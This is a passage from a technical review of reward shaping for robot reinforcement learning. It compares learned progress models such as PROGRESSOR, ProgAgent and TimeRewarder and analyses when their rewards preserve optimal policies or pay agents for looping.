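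*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) keeps the added reward but corrects it at every step. Bahrpeyma explains that the correction uses the agent's own value estimates to ensure that an action that is worse for the task stays worse after the added reward. The guarantee assumes that training ends in stable policies, and in practice the correction is only as good as the estimates.

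### Progress models that change while the agent learns

A progress model trained only on successful demonstrations can give high scores to the strange situations that a beginner gets into, which is a good reason to revise it during training. Three recent systems address this problem or simply improve the model as new images come in. *PROGRESSOR* (Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues) and *ProgAgent* (Tan, Adineera and Kim, 2026) train almost the same kind of model but turn its output into rewards differently. In the third system, Müller and Kudenko learn a potential from a vision-language model's comparisons of images.

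| System | Reward | Guarantee claimed | Guarantee it has |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROGRESSOR | Level of progress, in place of the task reward | None | None |
| ProgAgent | Discounted change in progress, with no task reward in the formula | Best policies unchanged, by the theorem for fixed potentials | None, since there is no task reward to preserve |
| Müller and Kudenko | Task reward plus discounted change in a learned score | Best policies unchanged, by the theorem for changing potentials | Right best policies for each version of the score, if both ends of every stored step are relabelled |

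PROGRESSOR's model takes the first image, the current image and an image of the goal, and predicts how far along the agent is. It outputs a normal distribution, and the reward is the mean minus 0.4 times the entropy, which measures the prediction's uncertainty. Training labels come from the position of frames in expert videos. While the agent learns, the model also trains on the agent's attempts, with a target of 0.9 times the model's current prediction. Ayalew and colleagues call this "push-back".

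Push-back can gradually remove the reward for places that no expert visits. It has much less effect on the reward for hovering at the third subgoal, because the expert videos keep training the model to predict 0.75 for that image. If the expert and push-back training count equally and assume the same uncertainty, the prediction for an image that occurs in both settles at the expert label divided by 1.1, which is 0.68 here.

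Ayalew and colleagues trained agents on six Meta-World tasks using 100 expert attempts per task. Push-back helped considerably with the harder tasks, such as opening a door and using a hammer. An older method that never updated its model on the agent's attempts failed on all six tasks. On the simplest task, reaching a point, the agent did well after a tenth of the training and then got worse, though it declined less without push-back. They suspect that the model kept penalising an agent that already behaved much like the expert. When a level reward replaces the task reward, revising the model in this way can change which behaviour is best.

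ProgAgent uses the model's mean prediction as a potential Φ and gives the agent a reward of γΦ(next) − Φ(current). The paper says that this guarantees policy invariance, citing the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell. However, every round of training changes the model. Within a round, the software scores all new attempts with the previous version of the model before updating it, which avoids mixing potentials from different versions. If an attempt continued into the next round, the software would also have to carry over the last potential from the old version.

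The absence of a task reward matters more. The formula seems to leave the final potential in the agent's total reward, so the agent's objective is to finish in a state that the current model scores highly. Each update to the model then changes that objective. Push-back is a particular concern because, in ProgAgent, it pulls predictions for the agent's own attempts, including successful ones, towards 0.

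In ProgAgent's main experiment, a simulated arm learned three tasks one after another. It succeeded in 98.8 per cent of attempts at pressing a button, 73.5 per cent at opening a door and 72.6 per cent at closing a window, compared with 75.3, 72.8 and 71.9 per cent for an agent that retrained on all its earlier data. Removing push-back substantially lowered success on the window task. The experiments omit the most informative comparison, between an agent trained on the predictor's level and one trained on its discounted change. PROGRESSOR and ProgAgent use nearly the same predictor, so this comparison would have come close to isolating the effect of the reward rule.

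Müller and Kudenko keep the task reward. Every 4,000 steps, their software uses the vision-language model to compare 20 new pairs of images, trains the score further and recalculates the shaping rewards in a buffer of up to 200,000 steps. The potential ranges from 0 to 0.9 and is 0 in terminal states. The upper limit is below the success reward of 1 so that reaching the goal still earns a positive reward when the potential drops to 0.

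They cite Devlin and Kudenko for the claim that these revisions are harmless. Bahrpeyma treats the claim as an open question, because the description doesn't specify how the software recalculates the stored rewards. If the software updated only the potential at the end of each step, the rewards would no longer telescope. Their algorithm is more naturally read as applying the new score to both ends of the step. In that case, the theorem for fixed potentials applies to each version of the buffer, but the theorem they cite does not, because it concerns a potential that changes as the episode unfolds.

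Their results are at least consistent with the narrower guarantee. The vision-language model often compared images poorly. In all four Meta-World tasks it preferred the second image at least 80 per cent of the time, whichever order the pair was shown in. On the button-pressing task, only 59.4 per cent of its answers were correct, compared with 49.5 per cent for always choosing the same position. Even so, agents learned that task faster than they did with a dense reward written by hand. Müller and Kudenko acknowledge that the frequent changes in reward may slow convergence, and suggest designing agents that expect them.

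A designer can avoid these questions by training the progress model first and then freezing it, as Nie and colleagues did. The theorem for fixed potentials then applies throughout training, as long as the state includes what the model uses. But a frozen model can't learn from mistakes that only the new agent makes, so its earlier training has to include enough failures.

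## Progress predicted from pairs of frames: TimeRewarder

*TimeRewarder* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, ICML 2026) predicts the change in progress directly. It trains a network that takes two neighbouring frames of an attempt and outputs the progress between them, which becomes the agent's reward for that step. Robo-Dopamine's model also compares two moments, but its software combines the comparisons into one score, Φ, before calculating a reward. TimeRewarder has no such score, so its rewards need not cancel out when the agent returns to where it was.

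### How the network learns

The training videos show successful attempts, without any record of the actions. For frames u and v of a video with T frames, the network learns to predict

d = (v − u)/(T − 1)

In a 101-frame video, the target is 0.10 for the pair (frame 21, frame 31) and −0.10 for the pair (frame 31, frame 21). The reversed pairs provide examples of lost progress, which successful videos otherwise lack.

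During reinforcement learning, the two frames are always one step apart, so accuracy matters most for small gaps. Liu and colleagues therefore choose each gap with a probability proportional to 1/gap. In a 101-frame video, 19 per cent of the training pairs are then adjacent frames, compared with 2 per cent if every pair were equally likely.

The network divides the range from −1 to 1 into 20 bins and outputs a probability for each. In training, each target is split between the two nearest bin centres. If these are −0.05 and 0.05, a target of 0.01 puts 40 per cent of the probability on the first and 60 per cent on the second. The predicted progress is the average of the bin centres, weighted by their probabilities. Standing still corresponds to an even split between these two bins, and shifting ten percentage points from one to the other changes the prediction by 0.01, so an error of that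 size is as large as one step in a 101-frame video.

After this training the network stays fixed, and the agent's reward is

r = predicted progress + α · success

where success is 1 if the task is complete and 0 otherwise. In the experiments, α is ten times the highest progress reward in the first 100 attempts.

### A loop that pays

Within one video, the training targets cancel around any loop, because they are differences between frame numbers. The predictions may not. Suppose the network gives these values for three frames, A, B and C:

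| Move | Predicted progress |
|---|---|
| A to B | 0.10 |
| B to C | 0.10 |
| C to A | −0.15 |

An agent that goes around the loop once returns to A having earned 0.05. These rewards can't be differences in a potential, because the first two moves imply that C's potential is 0.20 above A's, while the third implies that it is only 0.15 above. Such a potential exists only if the predictions sum to zero around every closed loop. The total from A to a given frame is then the same along every route and can serve as that frame's potential.

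With γ = 0.99, the value Liu and colleagues use, one round is worth 0.052 and looping for ever is worth 1.75. If the last prediction were −0.20, the rewards would be plain differences, and looping for ever would be worth only 0.10, which comes from the missing discount factor. The inconsistent prediction therefore adds far more to the value of looping than the missing discount factor does.

Whether looping earns more than finishing depends on the success reward. If 0.10 is the highest progress reward in the early attempts, α is 1. Suppose that success ends the episode, there is no time limit, and A is a quarter of the way through the task. Finishing from A then earns at most 1 for success and 0.75 for progress, and discounting reduces both, so looping forever earns more. If the episode continues after success, the agent can collect α at every step, up to 100 in total, and looping earns less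 than finishing.

Better training may not remove the loop. Each training pair comes from a single video, and the length of that video sets the scale of the pair's label. One video might go from A to B with a label of 0.10, another from B to C with a label of 0.10, and a third from A to C by a different route with a label of 0.15. A network that learned all three labels perfectly would still reward the loop.

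Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave prove a general version of this test that includes discounting in *Calculus on MDPs* (2022). In a task that never ends, an added reward is a discounted difference of bounded potentials exactly when it gives the same return on all endless routes from the same state. In the example, standing still at A earns 0 and looping earns 1.75, so the reward fails the test.

Ng and colleagues had shown that only potential-based rewards are safe if any state might follow any other. Jenner and colleagues strengthen this converse of the shaping theorem by proving that it also holds when the designer knows that some moves are impossible, as long as the agent might be able to choose between those that remain. This is closer to what a robot faces, since its arm can't move instantly to a distant position.

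### What reversed pairs secure

If reversing a pair of frames always negated the prediction, moving from A to B and straight back would earn 0 before discounting. Standing still would also earn 0, because reversing a pair of identical frames leaves it unchanged, and only 0 equals its own negative. Training on reversed pairs encourages this symmetry but does not guarantee it. A designer could enforce it by subtracting the prediction for the reversed pair from the original prediction and halving the result.

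Even exact symmetry doesn't prevent the three-frame loop. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) discusses the same problem in voting, where a majority may prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. Each comparison agrees with its reverse, but no single ranking fits all three.

Reversed videos may also look unlike real mistakes. A reversed video of a robot picking up a stick shows the gripper lowering the stick and letting go, whereas a clumsy robot drops it. Yu, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *WARP-RM* that their own model, which also learns from reversed playback, has this limitation. The model takes 32 frames at a time, sometimes sped up or slowed down, and predicts how far each frame is from the first. The differences between neighbouring predictions, averaged over overlapping windows, show how fast the task is advancing.

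In 23 of 24 cases from recordings of people folding T-shirts by remote control, the model predicted a lower speed during marked mistakes than during productive stretches of the same recording. The sample is small, but it suggests that reversed playback can help a model recognise real mistakes.

Yu and colleagues use the predictions to select which parts of human demonstrations a robot should imitate, not as rewards. With demonstrations of up to 90 seconds, a robot trained on the selected parts folded the shirt in 19 of 20 trials, compared with 2 of 20 for a robot trained on the full demonstrations. Loops are less of a concern here because the recordings already exist and no agent is learning to raise its score.

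### A frame that occurs twice

Liu and colleagues discuss a task in which a hand reaches for a drawer and later passes through the same position after putting an object inside. The frames are

o₀, o₁, o₂, o₃, o₁, goal

The first o₁ is four steps from the goal and the second is one step away. A model that receives only single frames can't distinguish them, so it learns the average distance, 2.5.

This also affects the predictions for pairs. Frame o₂ comes one step after the first o₁ but two steps before the second, so the move from o₁ to o₂ has targets of 0.2 and −0.4. If pairs with the same gap are equally likely, the software picks the one-step pair 1.6 times as often as the two-step pair, and the average target is −0.03. The move from o₃ to o₁ has the same average, while the move from o₂ to o₃ always has a target of 0.2. The agent therefore loses reward for two of these three correct moves.

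Going round all three frames gives a total reward of 0.14, even if the network has learned every average perfectly. If the software picked all pairs equally often, the three predictions would be −0.1, 0.2 and −0.1, which sum to zero. The loop's positive reward therefore comes from the sampling rule that improves accuracy for neighbouring frames.

The proposed remedy is to replace each frame with a window of the last few frames. The first o₁ follows o₀ and the second follows o₃, so the network can tell them apart and recover the correct distances of 1 and 4. But if the robot waits at o₁ for longer than the window covers, every frame in the window looks the same and the ambiguity returns. A stored count of matched subgoals would still distinguish the two visits. A window also doesn't force the predictions around a loop to sum to zero.

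Liu and colleagues list tasks with frequent back-and-forth movement as a current limitation. None of their reported experiments uses the window.

### The experiments

Liu and colleagues tested TimeRewarder on ten Meta-World tasks, with 100 videos per task and 200,000 interactions for each agent. In the main comparison, agents trained on other learned or matching rewards also received the success signal. TimeRewarder achieved almost perfect success on nine tasks. It had the highest final success rate and learned fastest on nine, and it outperformed Meta-World's hand-written dense reward on nine. They suggest that the hand-written rewards give too little guidance before the robot touches an object.

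TimeRewarder also did better overall than TemporalOT and ORCA. TemporalOT almost never succeeded when the attempts differed from the demonstrations. ORCA did better than automatic discount scheduling, an earlier method by some of the TimeRewarder researchers, but its results varied widely between tasks. The TimeRewarder paper attributes this variation to skipped frames and to ORCA's small rewards in long tasks.

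The conditions were hard for methods that compare images frame by frame, because the starting positions of the robot and objects varied widely and an attempt could look quite different from every video. TimeRewarder could train its image network on all 100 videos, while the matching methods compared each attempt with only the closest video. ORCA's designers had also trained their agents for five times as many steps. These results are good evidence for the complete method, but they don't isolate the effect of rewarding progress instead of the current level of match.

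Without the success signal, agents completed parts of the tasks but never succeeded within 200,000 interactions. Liu and colleagues point to the short training as the explanation. It remains open whether longer training would have led to success or to hovering and looping.

Removing parts of the method had the clearest effect on these tasks:

| Change to the method | Tasks with notable drops in success |
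|---|---|
| No reversed pairs | Pushing with a stick, basketball |
| All gaps sampled uniformly | Pushing with a stick, opening a window |
| One predicted number instead of 20 bins | Basketball, taking a nut off a peg |

Changing the number of bins or the size of α made little difference. Without reversed pairs, the network predicts only values from 0 to 1, so the agent never loses reward for undoing its work, as with the simulated bicycle. The paper attributes the drop in performance to failed grasps receiving credit as partial progress, but both effects could have contributed.

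The paper says that stalls, loops and lost progress earn low or negative rewards, but it reports no test of looping. It shows predictions for two failed attempts, each on a different task. In one, the robot grasps a ball but never lifts it, and in the other it makes a window-opening movement in mid-air. Another test checked whether predicted progress rises steadily along unseen successful videos. TimeRewarder did best, but a model can pass this test and still reward a loop.

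The trained agents had near-perfect success on nine tasks, so they mostly weren't looping instead of finishing on those tasks, at least with the success reward. A direct test would be to move the robot's arm around closed loops and add up the predictions.

### The variants whose rewards cancel

Liu and colleagues also trained a network to predict how far through the task a single frame is, from 0 to 1, and rewarded the agent for the change in this prediction from one frame to the next. Before discounting, these rewards add up to the last prediction minus the first, so an agent that loops back to the same frame earns nothing overall. Another variant predicted the progress since the first frame of the attempt and also rewarded the change. Both variants did worse than TimeRewarder.

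This doesn't show that a guarantee slows learning, because the single-frame network had less information and its training sampled frames uniformly, without emphasizing small differences. It might place two neighbouring frames at roughly the right points in the task and still get their order wrong. The pairwise network learns to predict the small difference between such frames directly.

These variants also lacked the full guarantee of policy invariance because their rewards omitted γ. That guarantee is about which behaviour is best, but the experiment measured how much the agents had learned after 200,000 interactions. A fairer test would convert TimeRewarder's own predictions into a potential and compare agents trained with each version.

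The version that predicted one number instead of 20 bins may have been closer to a potential than it appears. The main network processes the two frames separately, then applies a single linear layer to both results. If that layer outputs one number, the prediction is a score for the first frame plus a score for the second, plus a constant. If swapping the frames also exactly flipped the prediction's sign, the prediction would be a difference of potentials. This argument fails with 20 bins because the scores are converted into probabilities. The version with one number did worse on some tasks, but here too the change affected accuracy as well as the structure of the reward.

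### Fitting a potential to the predictions

Jiang and colleagues developed a method for ranking items such as films from incomplete ratings, which could also turn pairwise predictions into a potential. It gives each item one score and chooses the scores so that their differences match the pairwise comparisons as closely as possible. If F(a, b) is the predicted progress from frame a to frame b, the best potential minimises the sum of

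(Φ(b) − Φ(a) − F(a, b))²

over all the pairs. In the three-frame loop, this gives potentials of 0 for A, 0.083 for B and 0.167 for C. The changes around the loop are now 0.083, 0.083 and −0.167, which sum to zero.

Each original prediction was 0.017 higher than the fitted change. These leftovers measure how inconsistent the predictions are. If they come mostly from small loops among similar items, the order of very different items can still be reliable. For example, a robot model's predictions might put grasping before pushing correctly but get neighbouring frames wrong. Jenner and colleagues prove that, for a finite set of states, one can also split any reward into a discounted potential difference and a remainder.

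There are too many possible camera images to fit a separate score for each, so the designer would train a network to predict Φ from a single frame. Adding this potential to the task reward as ordinary shaping would leave the best policies unchanged. To visualise what their model had learned, Liu and colleagues used a version that predicts progress from the difference between two frames' features. If that version's last layer gave one number with no added constant, its predictions would be exact potential differences without further fitting.

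A simpler alternative is to use the running total of the predictions as a potential that depends on history. In the example, each loop raises the total by 0.05, but the agent loses the whole total when the episode ends, however many loops it has made.

### Deducting each payment later

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, keep the original bonuses but subtract each one later. They designed the method for curiosity bonuses, which reward an agent for exploring. If the agent receives a bonus F at one step, the software subtracts F/γⁿ from its reward n steps later. Dividing by γⁿ offsets the discounting over those n steps, so the bonus and the subtraction cancel in the return.

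The best policies stay the same if

- every episode ends, and by then the software has deducted each payment exactly once
- no deduction comes before its payment
- no payment depends on the agent's later actions

From any point in an episode onward, the shaping rewards cancel except for deductions for earlier rewards, which the agent can no longer change. TimeRewarder's predictions meet the last condition because each uses only the frames before and after the current step. Forbes and colleagues also prove that this method can reproduce every potential-based reward that meets their condition for preserving the best policies.

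They tested it in a small grid where the agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. A bonus for less-visited squares helped the agent learn but also encouraged it to delay finishing. The table gives the average number of steps to the goal after training, in the setting with the strongest incentive to delay. In one version, the software first subtracted the average bonus, so that the typical bonus was close to 0.

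| When the software deducts the bonus | Original bonus | Average bonus subtracted first |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 62.0 | – |
| One step later | 35.7 | 37.5 |
| Ten steps later | 37.6 | 38.0 |
| At the end of the episode | Did not learn | 51.2 |

Without any bonus, the agent did not learn within 10 million steps. In this setting, it learned fastest with a ten-step delay, taking about 1.2 million steps, compared with 6.1 million for the bonus without deductions.

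Delaying the deduction until the end of the episode can make it enormous. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 0.01 requires a deduction of 1.5 after 500 steps. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* reports deductions of around 10¹⁹ in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where episodes could last 4,500 steps. The agent learned to stand still and never scored.

Short delays have a different drawback for progress rewards. Suppose a robot makes steady progress worth 0.01 per step, and the software deducts each reward ten steps later. From the eleventh step, the robot receives 0.01 minus 0.011, a net reward of −0.001 per step, even though it is still making good progress. A potential fitted to the predictions would suit progress rewards better.

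The same five researchers later developed ADOPS, the correction based on the agent's own value estimates. One network estimates the future task reward and another the future added reward. Suppose an action lowers the expected task return by 0.03 but earns an added reward of 0.10, and the expected future added rewards are the same either way. ADOPS reduces the 0.10 to just under 0.03, so the action still looks worse. It would leave an added reward of 0.02 unchanged. If an action is at least as good for the task as the agent's usual behaviour, ADOPS can raise its added reward instead.

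ADOPS works without fixed episodes, and its rewards may depend on later actions. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, subtracting the curiosity bonus one step later gave significantly worse results than leaving it unchanged, while the best of three ADOPS variants did significantly better (p = 0.038). That variant introduced the correction gradually because the value estimates were poor early in training.

The same weakness could matter for a robot that has never completed its task. If the robot's estimated task return is 0 for every action, ADOPS has no basis for reducing the reward for looping.
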